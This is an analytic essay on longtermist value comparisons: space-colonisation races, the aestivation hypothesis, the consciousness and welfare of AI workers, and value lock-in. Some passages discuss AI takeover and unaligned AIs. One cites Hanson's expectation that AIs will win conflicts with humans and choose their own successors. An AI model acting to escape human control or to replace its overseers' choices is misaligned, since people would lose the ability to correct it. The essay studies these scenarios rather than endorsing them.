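Sending probes to every reachable galaxy would use up very little of the Sun's energy. Armstrong and Sandberg described how a civilisation not much more advanced than ours could do it. Machines take Mercury apart and build a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, using the power from the first collectors to build more. On their assumptions, this takes about 31 years. The swarm then launches probes to every reachable galaxy, each carrying a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams. The most energy-intensive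 version of the launch uses six hours of the Sun's output, less than a ten-trillionth of what the Sun will produce in its life. If the machines weighed 500 tonnes, the launch would use 11,400 years of the Sun's output, still only about a millionth of the lifetime total. Probes that arrive in a galaxy build their own collectors and send more probes to its stars, so two or three generations of probes are enough to settle almost every star.

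That is the cost when nobody else is competing. Rivals would want to go faster, and extra speed gets expensive. In *Space races*, Anders Sandberg considers a colony that can convert matter into energy perfectly. It turns a fraction *f* of its resources into probes and uses the rest to launch them. The speed of the probes is then

*v* = *c* √(1 − *f*²)

where *c* is the speed of light. A colony that burns half of its resources gets 87 per cent of the speed of light. If it burns 90 per cent it gets 99.5, and burning 99 per cent gets it to 99.995. The probes also have to slow down when they arrive, and this takes more fuel the faster they go. A perfect rocket that set out at 94 per cent of the speed of light would have to weigh nearly six times as much as its cargo.

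A colony at the front might thus burn almost all the resources it puts into ships, but those could be a small share of what it owns. Sandberg's figures imply that the mass of one solar system could send at least 5,000 tonnes of probes to every star in the reachable universe at 96 per cent of the speed of light. Useful speed is also limited, because at high speeds a grain of dust hits with the energy of a bomb and thin gas becomes intense radiation. Once a colony has enough energy to reach that limit, more energy doesn't make its ships any faster. Sandberg concludes that the resources used for speed would be very small compared with what the colonists could reach.

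He makes two exceptions. First, if dust destroys most of the probes on a route, the number needed to get one through rises exponentially with distance, which could use up any amount of matter. Second, rivals who have both reached the speed limit may send more probes to improve their odds of landing first.

Rivals could also use resources on weapons. In his notes on Carlsmith's talk about whether good values can compete, Schaeffer (2025) lists both arms races and burning the cosmic commons as competition that leaves every participant worse off. *Space races* largely sets war aside. It assumes that nobody can take a system by force, because the defenders could destroy its resources first and leave the invader with a loss. But that loss would not deter an invader who wanted to deny the system to its owners.

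The argument in the comment *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists* depends on this kind of waste. Strategy-stealing is the idea that a group can keep its share of resources by copying whatever its rivals do, as the Eudaimonians do. The comment objects that colonising space is closer to a tragedy of the commons than to dividing a fixed prize, since a group can claim more by burning more resources. Someone replied that a destructive race is possible but pretty unlikely, because few of those involved would have locust-like values and the others would find it easy to negotiate.

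The discussion that followed produced a small model of the race. Two players each own half of a galaxy and compete for a second, empty one. Each burns some amount of what they own, and they divide the empty galaxy in proportion to what each has burned. If A burns *c*ᴀ and B burns *c*ʙ, A ends up with

0.5 − *c*ᴀ + *c*ᴀ / (*c*ᴀ + *c*ʙ)

When each side burns 0.25, half of what it started with, neither can gain by changing how much it burns. They then split the second galaxy evenly, as they would have if each had burned the same tiny amount. Together they have burned a quarter of the two galaxies.

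More players would burn more. Ten would burn 90 per cent of the first galaxy, or 45 per cent of the two together. But the model also limits the waste, because players can't burn what they don't yet own. If they start with one galaxy and compete for a hundred, they burn all of the one and lose only about 1 per cent of the total. If two players already own a hundred galaxies and compete for one more, they burn only half a galaxy, because the prize is so small. No single round can destroy more than half of the total. To use up most of the universe, the players would have to burn their winnings in round after round, and each new prize would have to be about as large as what they already held. That gets harder near the end, because colonists nine-tenths of the way to the final frontier have already reached 73 per cent of everything, which leaves only 27 per cent to compete for.

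It is also unclear how quickly anyone could use up a star. Colonists in a hurry could use very little of its light, but someone in the discussion suggested using small black holes to convert matter directly into energy, which might be much faster. Another participant said he used to think an uncoordinated race would probably squander most of the galaxy's resources. After looking into it, he lowered his confidence to about 30 per cent, though he knew of no strong argument either way.

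The physics gives little reason to expect colonists to burn most of the universe for speed. A race in numbers or weapons could burn much more, but nobody has shown how much it would burn. The growth argument requires waste on that scale nearly everywhere, until late in the expansion. Even then, it would show only that growth had used up the resources. Fuel that pushes a ship or fires a weapon doesn't run any minds, so most of what the race burned might produce no experience.

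### Waiting for a colder universe

The same amount of energy may power far more computation in the distant future than it does now. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, proposed that this is why we see no aliens. Under their aestivation hypothesis, named after the way some animals sleep through hot summers, advanced civilisations might have claimed their territory long ago and gone dormant until the universe gets colder.

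It starts from a result in physics called Landauer's principle. A computer that erases one bit of information has to give off at least

*E* = *kT* ln 2

of energy as heat, where *T* is the temperature of its surroundings and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Computers can avoid erasing bits during most steps of a calculation, but they have to erase some to correct errors and to free up memory. At half the temperature, the same energy pays for twice as many erasures. The coldest surroundings available in most places are the faint radiation left over from the early universe, now at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. As space expands, this radiation cools. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 10⁻³⁰ degrees, set by radiation that comes from the expansion itself. A unit of energy would then pay for 10³⁰ times as many erasures as today.

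If that were right, it would outweigh every other factor in this comparison. Using the Earth's mass at the end could power more computation than burning the whole observable universe now. Colonists could burn all but a millionth of their resources during growth, and the remainder would still support 10²⁴ times as much computation as everything they had burned.

The practical gain would be smaller. Sandberg and colleagues think that below about a hundred-millionth of a degree, most errors would come from quantum effects, which further cooling would not prevent. The background will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, when the same energy would allow about 270 million times as much computation as it does today. Computation would also have to be very slow, because a machine heats up whenever it erases a bit and must then cool down. Near the final temperature, even a machine the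 size of a supercluster of galaxies would have to wait 10¹⁷ years after each erasure. Ord describes a similar possible gain but warns that nobody may be able to build hardware that works in such cold.

The hypothesis also requires a sleeping civilisation to stop its own members from waking early to use the resources, and to keep everyone else out. Sandberg and colleagues expect defenders to have an advantage, since they can build up equipment at home while attackers have to send theirs across space. But they find it hard to judge whether either condition would be met.

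Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, argued that there is no reason to wait for the universe to cool before computing. Erasing a bit moves disorder (entropy) from the computer's memory to somewhere else. They objected that the aestivation argument depends on the assumption that this disorder can only go into the background radiation, where disposing of it takes less energy when the radiation is colder. But today's universe is full of things that are far from equilibrium with each other and so could take in more disorder.

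Suppose a civilisation has one hot object and one cold one. An engine running between them can power the erasure and put the disorder into the cold object. The civilisation can go on like this until the two are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase is

(*S*max − *S*) / ln 2

where *S* is the entropy the objects start with, in natural units, and *S*max is the most they could hold with the same energy. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in this formula, so the number is the same today as in a trillion years.

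A civilisation would have a reason to wait only after it had taken control of all the matter it could reach and brought all of it to equilibrium. Its only remaining source of work would then be the temperature difference between the warm matter and the cooling sky. If it used each small drop in the sky's temperature as it came, it would gain almost nothing, because halving the size of the drops doubles their number but cuts the gain from each to a quarter, so the total shrinks towards zero. If it waited for the sky to reach its final temperature, it could erase a number of bits inversely proportional to that temperature, and that number might be enormous.

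Bennett and colleagues add that the cooling sky gives a civilisation an extra reason to seize territory, because even inert matter at equilibrium can store waste. This makes a race for territory more likely, however it affects the amount each colony burns.

The rebuttal shows that a careful civilisation can compute now without giving up a later bonus, provided it keeps its waste heat in things it controls. It doesn't show that most computation would happen during the growth phase. Colonists in a race would probably be less careful and scatter exhaust and heat across open space. The rebuttal also doesn't rule out a very large bonus at the end. Bennett and colleagues say only that it is unclear whether a more realistic model of the universe would still allow one.

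It therefore seems best not to rely on the factor of 10³⁰, since the case for stasis holds without it. If resources are mostly a flow, the length of stasis is enough to support the case. If they are mostly a stock, the case holds as long as the race leaves a good part of it unburned. An owner whose neighbours made it too dangerous to wait for the universe to cool could still use the stock at today's temperatures.

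## Whether working minds hold much of the value

Economic growth can have value in itself only if the work involves minds whose lives go well or badly. How much value it has depends on how good those working lives are per unit of energy or computation, compared with lives created for their own sake.

### How good work would have to be

Let *s* be the share of all resources that go to instrumental activity, including the guarding and repairing that continue in stasis. Let *a* be the share of the remainder that owners spend on deliberately creating value. Set the value density of deliberate creation at 1, and let *e* be the value density of work on the same scale. Work then holds more value than deliberate creation when

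*s* × *e* > (1 − *s*) × *a*

Suppose, for illustration, that work takes nine-tenths of all resources and that owners spend a tenth of the remainder on creating value. If *e* is 0.001, deliberate creation produces about eleven times as much value as work. If *e* is 0.1, work produces nine times as much as deliberate creation. The two are equal when *e* is about 0.011. The table gives this break-even value for other cases.

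| Share of resources spent on work (*s*) | *a* = 10% | *a* = 1% | *a* = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.99 | 0.099 |
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.009 |
| 50% | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 90% | 0.011 | 0.0011 | 0.00011 |

If *e* were above 1, minds built for work would have better lives than minds built to have good lives, which is hardly possible if their builders are competent. So if work takes only 1 per cent of resources and owners spend a tenth of the rest on creating value, working minds cannot hold more value than that spending creates. The physics of expansion gives little reason to expect *s* to be large, so the argument that working minds hold much of the value usually depends on a high *e*.

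The exception is a future in which nobody creates value deliberately. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at significantly less than 50 per cent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences even lower. If it cared about neither, *a* would be zero, and working minds would hold any value there was.

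It helps to split *e* into three factors:

*e* = *m* × *c* × *w*

Here *m* is the share of instrumental resources that runs minds instead of engines and machinery, *c* is the share of that thinking that is conscious, and *w* is how good the conscious part is per unit of computation, compared with deliberate creation. Greenblatt's claim that side effects add up to little implies that the product is small. For space travel, *m* is probably low, since probes are mostly machinery and, as Shulman pointed out, weapons and antimatter factories do little computing for their size. But research, design and trade are almost entirely thinking, so their *m* could be close to 1. People disagree mainly about *c* and *w*.

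### Whether efficient workers would be conscious

In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, Hanson says joy is likely to be common among minds, but he doesn't argue for it. Yudkowsky and Soares had written that a machine could feel joy if people carefully built it to, but that they don't expect machines to feel joy otherwise.

Their best guess is that a mind doesn't need consciousness to work efficiently. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion in 1997, chose its moves by estimating how likely they were to win. It would not have played better if it had felt pleasure and pain. *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, another part of the supplement, adds a comparison from biology. Fireflies make light with a chemical reaction in their own cells, deep-sea anglerfish host glowing bacteria, and engineers have found other ways. Consciousness may likewise be one of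 many ways to do whatever it does for humans. An AI that started with some of the machinery of consciousness might find more efficient ways to do the same work and discard that machinery.

Yudkowsky and Soares also mention AIXI, a one-line equation that defines an ideal reasoner. No step in the equation looks conscious, yet in theory AIXI could solve an enormous range of problems. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because AIXI would need infinite computing power and the question here is what the most efficient finite mind would be like. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that consciousness might depend on some subtler part of thinking that the equation leaves out. They also accept that the most efficient form of some very deep kind of thinking may be conscious, but they doubt that an AI making tiny titanium cubes would use most of its matter and energy for such thinking. In that case *c*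 would be small but not zero.

Global workspace theory, a leading account of consciousness in the brain, gives some support to the opposite view. It holds that many unconscious processes run in parallel and compete for attention. The brain broadcasts the winning process's output to the others, which update memories and choose actions in response, and we experience this broadcast as consciousness. Brian Tomasik discusses the theory in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Dialogue on Suffering Subroutines* (2013) and quotes the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who expects large AIs to monitor their own states and share the results widely, since otherwise they could hardly act coherently for long. If such sharing is enough for consciousness, capable working systems would mostly be conscious to some degree.

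Tomasik accepts that news reporting and stock exchanges might then be slightly conscious too. Many people would take that as a reason to reject the theory, or at least this use of it. A footnote to the dialogue contains a more cautious reading, from a conversation with the philosopher David Chalmers. Even if information in the brain is conscious only when in the workspace, it would be a big leap to conclude that every system with a workspace is conscious.

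Carlsmith leaves the question open. If any sophisticated mind that can examine and model itself is conscious, then even a world of "locusts" would contain a lot of consciousness, because locusts need to be superintelligent to build good spaceships. He finds it harder to believe that pleasure would survive in the same way. He worries in general that strong pressure to increase only one of two things that usually go together will separate them.

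Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, describes how productive work might continue without consciousness. In this scenario, people copy their minds into computers, and engineers learn to isolate the parts that handle arithmetic, language or planning and to connect parts from different minds. Parts that follow a common standard work together better and earn more. The copied people begin to rent such parts instead of using their own, first for accounting and later for managing their lives. Those who insist on doing everything themselves, like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, lose out to more efficient competitors. Eventually there may be a rich and complicated economy with no complete minds left to enjoy it.

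Markets of separate modules wouldn't replace whole minds if roughly human-like minds were the most efficient unit, for instance because a language module worked well only with the arithmetic module it had developed alongside. Bostrom sees no strong reason to expect that, since computers can copy and connect modules in ways that brains can't. He offers the scenario only as a possibility, to show that evolution need not keep producing things we value. The scenario also assumes that the modules feel nothing, separately or together. If sharing information widely is enough for consciousness, a market of modules might be conscious too.

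Hanson acknowledges in *AI is Acceleration* that we have some prior beliefs about which physical systems are conscious but almost no data. With so little evidence, neither his optimism about joy nor Yudkowsky and Soares's pessimism deserves much confidence.

### What existing AIs can tell us

Recent work has made people take machine consciousness more seriously, but it doesn't estimate how common consciousness would be among efficient AI workers. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AIs will soon be conscious or have robust aims of their own, and recommends that companies start assessing AIs for both. In *Are you saying machines will become conscious?*, Yudkowsky and Soares guess that today's AIs are probably not conscious, though they become less certain every year. Companies train AIs to imitate human communication, so an AI will describe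 feelings whether or not it has any, and its descriptions are poor evidence that it does.

Carlsmith defended the possibility of digital consciousness in *Consciousness and Competition*, a 2025 episode of Forethought's podcast ForeCast. Suppose you discovered that your brain was a computer made of gold. If someone ran the same program on a silver computer, the copy would behave just as you do, including reporting that it was conscious. Nothing in the program checks which metal it runs on, so it would be strange if you were conscious and the copy weren't.

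Real brains may not be computers in this sense. They depend on particular molecules, and it may be impossible to replace their parts one at a time without changing how they work. Critics also point out that a simulated rainstorm doesn't make anyone wet. Carlsmith thinks people on his side dismiss these objections too quickly, but he thinks the objections fall far short of showing that only living tissue can be conscious.

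The argument bears less on *e* than on whether good digital lives are possible at all. It applies most directly to copies of minds that are already conscious, and an efficient worker might be nothing like them. If digital consciousness is impossible, neither working AIs nor the digital minds that a benevolent owner wanted to create would have experiences. Anyone who wanted to fill a galaxy with good lives would then have to create biological creatures.

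Carlsmith also compared the computation done by AIs and human brains. On his very rough estimate, a human brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second. Training Grok 4, the largest publicly known model at the time of his estimate, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or roughly as many as a brain performs in 10,000 years. A million such runs a year would match the computation of the whole human population. He expects biological brains eventually to do only a tiny fraction of all computation. These figures suggest that working minds could be extremely numerous. They measure experience only if an operation in an AI carries as much of it as an operation in a brain, which is disputed.

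### How good a working life would be

Hanson's book *The Age of Em* describes working minds with good lives in unusual detail. Its "ems" are computer copies of particular human brains. Employers make enormous numbers of copies of the most productive people and pay them subsistence wages. Ems work for most of their waking hours, and many exist only long enough to finish a single task. But they live in comfortable virtual worlds, never need to be hungry or ill, and are good at their work. Hanson thinks most of them would find their lives worth living.

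An accurate copy of a human brain is about the most plausible candidate for a conscious machine. But in *Would Maximally Efficient Work Be Fun?*, a passage from *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) warns against guessing how such a copy would feel at work by imagining ourselves in its place. Its owners could adjust its mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or brain surgery. Owners seeking the highest return would choose whichever mood made it most productive.

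Human happiness is weak evidence about what mood digital workers would have. In worldwide surveys, people rate their happiness at 3.1 on average on a scale from 1 to 4, and their balance of good and bad feelings averages about 0.52 on a scale from −1 to 1. If moderate happiness has helped people in most times and occupations, it might also help digital copies of them. But a disposition that helped hunter-gatherers may not help a digital worker. People may also have evolved to be cheerful partly to show others that they were healthy and doing well, which would make them happier than their work requires.

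Bostrom adds that nobody knows which mood is most productive. Joyful workers might be more prone to flights of fancy, and an anxious determination to avoid mistakes might suit most jobs better, but the most productive mood could equally be joyful eagerness. Pleasant surroundings would be easy to provide, since a virtual mountaintop palace takes few more resources than a virtual office.

Play and art might survive in a competitive economy if they helped workers show off their abilities. Dancing and joking, for example, may be signals that are hard to fake, like a peacock's tail. In his 2004 paper, Bostrom doubts that such signals would do much to protect good lives. Much of the display in nature serves to attract mates, which digital minds don't need because they can reproduce by copying. An auditor could also inspect a worker's mind and certify its abilities, which might take far fewer resources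 than having it write poetry. Many displays also have little value in themselves. Kwakiutl chiefs in the American Northwest, for example, competed by destroying large amounts of their own wealth. If leisure gave workers no competitive advantage, they might spend their whole lives on drudgery that slightly improves some measure of output.

AIs designed from scratch might have no moods to adjust. Bostrom suggests that an advanced AI could choose its actions by calculating how well each outcome would serve its goals, without anything that works like pleasure or pain. But Falk Lieder, in a comment under a repost of Hanson's review, expects any mind with limited resources to have detectors that signal when it has achieved something useful. Lieder was explaining why people like ice cream. In working AIs, the signals would also serve some of the functions of pleasure, whether or not the AIs felt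 anything.

Even a happy worker could have a low *e*, because its life is measured against the best life anyone could create using the same resources. Suppose a contented em needs as much computation as a human brain, and a designer who left out everything needed only for work could produce equally good experiences with a thousandth as much. The em's *e* would then be 0.001.

This example assumes that only the quality of experience matters. Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be a tragedy to fill the galaxies with copies of the smallest brain that can feel pleasure instead of varied people who care about one another. If the best lives involve friendship, curiosity and achievement, they need minds large enough for those things. Such minds might use about as much computation as a skilled worker, and a worker who loved its job and its colleagues might reach an *e* of 0.1 or more. People who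 agree about what workers' lives would be like could therefore still disagree about *e* by a factor of a hundred.

### Why work might subtract value

If working lives are bad, *e* is negative and more work makes the future worse. Tomasik coined the phrase "suffering subroutines" for small processes inside a larger computation that might suffer while they do something useful. In his dialogue, he imagines an AI that tries to understand string theory by dividing the work among many research teams, which compete for computing time by producing good results. When one team makes a discovery, the good news spreads through the team and reinforces whatever led to it.

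The AI could motivate its teams with what the philosopher David Pearce calls gradients of bliss, so that they always feel good and feel even better when they make a discovery. Or it could keep them in constant discomfort that a discovery briefly relieves. If the two designs worked equally well, an owner who cared about the teams could choose the first without losing any productivity.

Tomasik argues in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2011) that even an AI whose only goal was to make paperclips would need working minds. It would use scientists and engineers to design its factories, and intelligent robots to run them. It might also simulate the evolution of life on many planets to learn what aliens are like, and if it expected a war, it might simulate the battles in detail. Tomasik puts the chance that colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause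 more suffering than it prevents at about 70 per cent. This estimate doesn't count happiness, so it doesn't imply that the colonised universe would be bad on balance.

Shulman replied that such subroutines can also be happy. Tomasik also expects that workers designed for a task would enjoy it. Humans evolved to dislike effort because it uses energy, but a designer could make a robot want to do the job it was built for. The robot might still find wasted effort mildly unpleasant.

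It can be hard to tell whether a simple worker's experiences are good or bad, even if one knows exactly how it works. In *What are suffering subroutines*, on his site Reducing Suffering, Tomasik considers an agent that learns from numerical rewards. Whether the rewards are positive or negative doesn't settle whether the agent feels pleasure or pain, because its designer can change their signs without changing how it behaves. If the agent compares plans by adding up their rewards over *n* steps, adding a constant *k* to every reward raises the total for every plan by *n* × *k*, so the agent ranks the plans exactly as before. For example, adding 10 turns rewards between −8 and −2 into rewards between 2 and 8, but the agent behaves the same way.

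The constant matters if the agent can stop early. An agent does best to stop at once if it expects only negative rewards and to continue if it expects positive ones. Tomasik suggests a similar test for minds that can think about their own experiences, which is whether they would rather be unconscious for a while. Employers might not let their workers act on such a preference, though. Bostrom's bleakest example is a worker who runs uphill on a treadmill, in pain, knowing that the next break is 49 years away and will be the worker's death. He thinks it would be desirable to give workers some way to end their lives if those lives became permanently worse than nothing.

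Failing at a task might feel worse than working on it. A commenter on Shulman's post about patient colonists suggested that a probe that ran out of energy might feel something like an animal starving to death. In Hanson's model most probes never arrive, so there could be a vast number of such deaths. Shulman replied that even if the programs that control colonisation had the worst experiences possible, his conclusions would hardly change, because probes do little computing and run at higher temperatures than later machines could.

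His answer is persuasive where *s* and *m* are small. If work takes 1 per cent of all resources and owners spend a tenth of the rest on creating value, working lives would have to be about ten times as bad as the best lives are good before they cancelled the benefit. If work takes nine-tenths of resources, an *e* of only −0.011 is enough. (Moral views that give extra weight to suffering would reach that point sooner.)

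An *e* near zero is more plausible than a large positive or negative one, because employers would select workers only for their output. The main reason for doubt is that strong feelings might be an efficient way to motivate a mind, as they seem to have been for animals.

### What alignment would change

Suppose that work takes the same share of resources in both futures, and let *e*a and *e*u be its value density under aligned and unaligned AIs. Work then adds

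*s* × (*e*a − *e*u)

to the difference in value between them. If competition dictates how everyone builds their workers, *e*a equals *e*u and this term is zero, however much value or misery work holds.

Carlsmith fears that the most efficient political regime might exploit its workers, which would put rulers who refused to cause suffering at a disadvantage. Bostrom (2004) argues that only a "singleton", a power with no rivals, could reliably protect good lives from this kind of competition. A singleton could tax the use of mindless modules and subsidise minds that enjoy their lives. If a local government did the same, neighbours who cared only about output would outcompete it.

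The share that owners lost by giving their workers good lives would depend on how many resources those lives required and how many generations of colonists competed. If colonists could cross the reachable universe in a few long journeys, owners could devote a small part of their resources to their workers' welfare and still keep most of their share.

If aligned owners did raise *e*, work could account for much of the difference that alignment makes. Suppose they raise *e* to 0.1 and use a tenth of their remaining resources to create value deliberately, while unaligned AIs do neither and their workers feel nothing. If work takes a tenth of all resources, it adds 0.01 to the difference in value and deliberate creation adds 0.09. If work takes nine-tenths, it adds 0.09 and deliberate creation adds 0.01.

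It is uncertain whether owners would give up some productivity for the welfare of their AIs. *The AI welfare movement's uncertainty principle* quotes a document in which Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, says it "genuinely cares about Claude's well-being". Saying this is easier than accepting a less productive model for Claude's sake. Shulman is more hopeful, because he thinks people like to do the right thing when it requires very little sacrifice.

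Owners who cared about their workers might also decide that the workers should feel nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if companies find a way to make their AIs less likely to be conscious, they should use it, at least in present conditions, to avoid mistreating them. If aligned owners kept to that policy forever, *e*a would be zero. This would prevent a great deal of suffering if working lives were going to be bad, but if they were going to be good, the aligned future would lose that value, while the unaligned future might keep it.

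An unaligned AI could have a selfish reason to make work pleasant. If it could feel pleasure and ran its economy with copies of itself, it would be choosing working conditions for minds just like its own, whereas a human owner does not have to live the lives of the AIs that work for them. An AI that felt nothing, or that built its workers as separate tools, would not have this reason.

Suffering in the simple processes that make up larger systems might complicate the comparison further. Tomasik suggests in *What are suffering subroutines* that a paradise of simulated human-like minds could contain more of these suffering subroutines than galaxies full of paperclip factories. Human-like minds are complicated and the processes inside them are fairly intelligent, whereas comparatively simple robots might be able to run a factory. He adds that a paperclip-making AI could cause a great deal of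 suffering in other ways, such as by simulating evolution. He has not decided how much suffering subroutines matter, but writes that for anyone who thinks they matter a lot, the total amount of computation might be a better guide to future suffering than how humanely a civilisation treats its more sophisticated minds.

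## Whether today's alignment lasts until growth ends

Aligning AIs today can affect what happens after growth stops only if the values they start with still matter then. Innovation might finish within a century or two if growth speeds up as Hanson has projected, but settling the most distant galaxies would take billions of years, and no human institution has kept its aims for even ten thousand years.

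### How steady values would have to be

Suppose, for illustration, that each century carries a 1 per cent chance that the values that determine how resources are used change permanently. The chance that the original values survive *n* centuries is then 0.99ⁿ, which is about 0.37 after ten thousand years and about 10⁻⁴⁴ after a million. For the original values to have an even chance of surviving a million years, the risk per century would have to be about one in 14,000, and for ten billion years, about one in 140 million.

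The values also have to last while their owners use the resources. If the chance of losing them is 1 per cent per century, they last ten thousand years on average, a hundred-millionth of a trillion-year stasis. Owners who expected to lose control could burn a stock of fuel early, but they couldn't make stars release their energy sooner.

These low figures assume that the risk never falls. Suppose there is a 90 per cent chance that it stays at 1 per cent per century forever, and a 10 per cent chance that values soon stop changing. Today's values then have almost exactly a 10 per cent chance of surviving a million years, nearly all of it from the second possibility. So the stasis argument depends on how likely *lock-in* is, a state in which the values that control resources stop changing for a very long time. *Value drift*, the change of those values over time, has been normal throughout history,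 but it may not continue forever.

Let *p* be the share of the gap in stasis that remains after any drift. The difference between the aligned and unaligned futures becomes

D = (Ga − Gu) + *p* × (Sa − Su)

where Sa and Su are what stasis would be worth if the original values lasted.

Even if the original values are certain to change, *p* can be well above zero. Suppose an unaligned AI keeps a worthless goal forever, while human values drift until they produce only a tenth of the good that present values would. Then *p* is 0.1. Humans might also change for the better, as Greenblatt expects, and aligned AIs would follow them. For *p* to be zero, both futures must end up equally good, perhaps because the same pressures shape both.

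### The case for lock-in

The fullest argument for lock-in is *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do nearly all the work people can. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill illustrates the argument with a dominant world power that wants its constitution to last forever. It trains an AGI to understand and enforce the constitution, and builds its police and military machines to obey it. It stores copies of the AGI in many places. Because the values of working AIs might shift as they learn, it reloads the original AGI from time to time to check them.

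Copying is very effective against accidents. Suppose each of ten copies has an independent one in a thousand chance of failing in any year, and technicians replace failed copies annually. The chance that all ten fail in the same year is 10⁻³⁰. But copies don't help if the owners decide to change the constitution, if an enemy attacks all the copies at once, or if something happens that the constitution's drafters didn't foresee.

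Past rulers couldn't lock in their values because they died and couldn't choose what their successors believed. MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him and filling the Politburo, the army and the police with copies. Rulers could also design citizens who sincerely supported them, so a dictatorship might not need surveillance. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. If moral progress has depended on new generations seeing things afresh, people who choose their descendants' values might end it without meaning to. Others might alter their own minds, like a religious zealot who makes himself unable to doubt.

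There would also be fewer shocks from outside. Once nothing important is left to invent, no new weapon or industry can overturn the existing order. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If several powers remained but each could easily defend what it held, none could conquer another. Star systems may be this easy to defend, as Hanson assumed in 2008, so the way they are first divided could last forever.

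A government could stay in power indefinitely without planning that far ahead at the start. Forethought describes one that secures its power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, then another forty, and so on, and calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Because the periods keep doubling, 17 of them cover a million years and 30 cover ten billion. If the government has a 1 per cent chance of failing in each period, it has an 84 per cent chance of lasting a million years and a 74 per cent chance of lasting ten billion. With a 10 per cent chance of failure per period, these figures fall to 17 and 4 per cent.

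MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover, so takeover would account for less than a sixth of the variance. That could still be a lot, because if takeover had an even chance of happening, a sixth of the variance would correspond to a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations between the average future with a takeover and the average one without.

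The argument for lock-in is still mostly a list of mechanisms that nobody has tried. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, Holden Karnofsky names lock-in as a weak point in his case that this could be the most important century in history, and calls his own treatment of it hand-wavy. A reader of Forethought's essays also objected that lasting effects aren't enough, because we must also be able to predict whether they will be good. Immortality, for example, would certainly shape the future, but it is unclear whether for the better.

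People who expect most effects of our actions to fade often make an exception for extinction. Forethought thinks this exception is weaker than it looks. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if nothing on Earth did, he gives about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If these replacements did as well as we would, preventing extinction might be worth 75 per cent less than it seems. In this report's first invented example, lowering the risk of extinction would then be worth less than three times as much as the same amount of progress on alignment, rather than eleven times as much. The exception doesn't extend to AI takeover, which probably wouldn't end civilisation.

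### Descendants who change

Hanson expects values to keep changing. In *AI is Acceleration*, he points out that descendants have always changed their values, even when their ancestors disapproved, and have eventually become strong enough to win most conflicts with them. Ancestors have still made great sacrifices to help their descendants prosper. Because people now live longer and culture changes faster, a wider range of conflicting values coexists. Hanson expects AIs, because they will literally descend from us, to change their priorities too and win conflicts with humans, perhaps sooner than other descendants would have.

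He adds that preventing this would take "unprecedented powers" over descendants. MacAskill could accept that, since an AGI that enforces a constitution forever would be one. They disagree about whether anyone will gain and keep such powers. History is good evidence of what happens without them, but it provides little evidence about a future in which someone has them.

Hanson also doubts that people must exert all their influence before AIs become powerful. In his review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, he suggests that people might have a long period in which to respond to AIs' behaviour and reward what they like. A reader quoted the philosopher Maarten Boudry, who compares AIs to dogs. Dogs evolve, but breeders decide which ones reproduce and have made most of them friendly. AI companies likewise decide which models to develop and release. This control could correct early mistakes, but only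 while people make those decisions. If descendants win most conflicts, as Hanson expects, AIs may eventually choose their own successors.

If values keep drifting in both futures, *p* is probably small, and today's alignment matters mainly for the growth phase. However, humans' and AIs' descendants can both change without becoming alike. Hanson's view reduces the importance of stasis most if culture and competition push them in the same direction.

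### Futures that nobody chooses

Competition could push them in the same direction even if nobody wants it to. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, calls this an evolutionary future, meaning one that competition brings about though almost nobody would have chosen it. His example is farming. Early farmers were sicker and worse fed than hunter-gatherers, but the same land could feed more of them, so they tended to win fights over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die, an outcome that nobody chose for humanity or could have stopped.

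If Assadi's argument is right, the end of innovation is less reassuring than Forethought suggests. Technology now changes so fast that competition has little time to weed out wasteful customs. If technology stopped changing, the same practices would stay advantageous for as long as competition lasted, and selection would have time to spread them. The end of innovation would help rulers without rivals preserve their values, but it could make values less secure if rivalry continued.

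According to Assadi, three things could prevent an evolutionary future. They are a world government, strong coordination among many powers, and a strong advantage for defenders, which would let people ignore their competitors. He thinks it hard to see how humanity could choose its future without at least one of them. If that is right, the probability of an evolutionary future is at least

P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

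For example, if the three probabilities are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, their product is 0.21. In that fifth of cases, selection would decide what the owners of resources wanted, whoever had built their ancestors, and *p* would be close to zero. For the product to be as low as 1 per cent, each safeguard would need about a 78 per cent chance of arising where the ones before it had failed.

Any of these safeguards also has to last. A world government that ruled for a million years and then broke up would have prevented competition for only a small part of the future. MacAskill and Assadi both discuss the idea that coordination might rely on machines that rivals build together to enforce a treaty. But one side could hide a flaw in them. Assadi describes a 2015 contest to write software for nuclear warhead inspections that would secretly give false results but look sound to expert judges. The winning program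 could accept an object with hardly any nuclear material as a warhead, which would let a country pretend to disarm. Rivals would have much more to gain by tampering with an AGI meant to enforce a treaty for a billion years.

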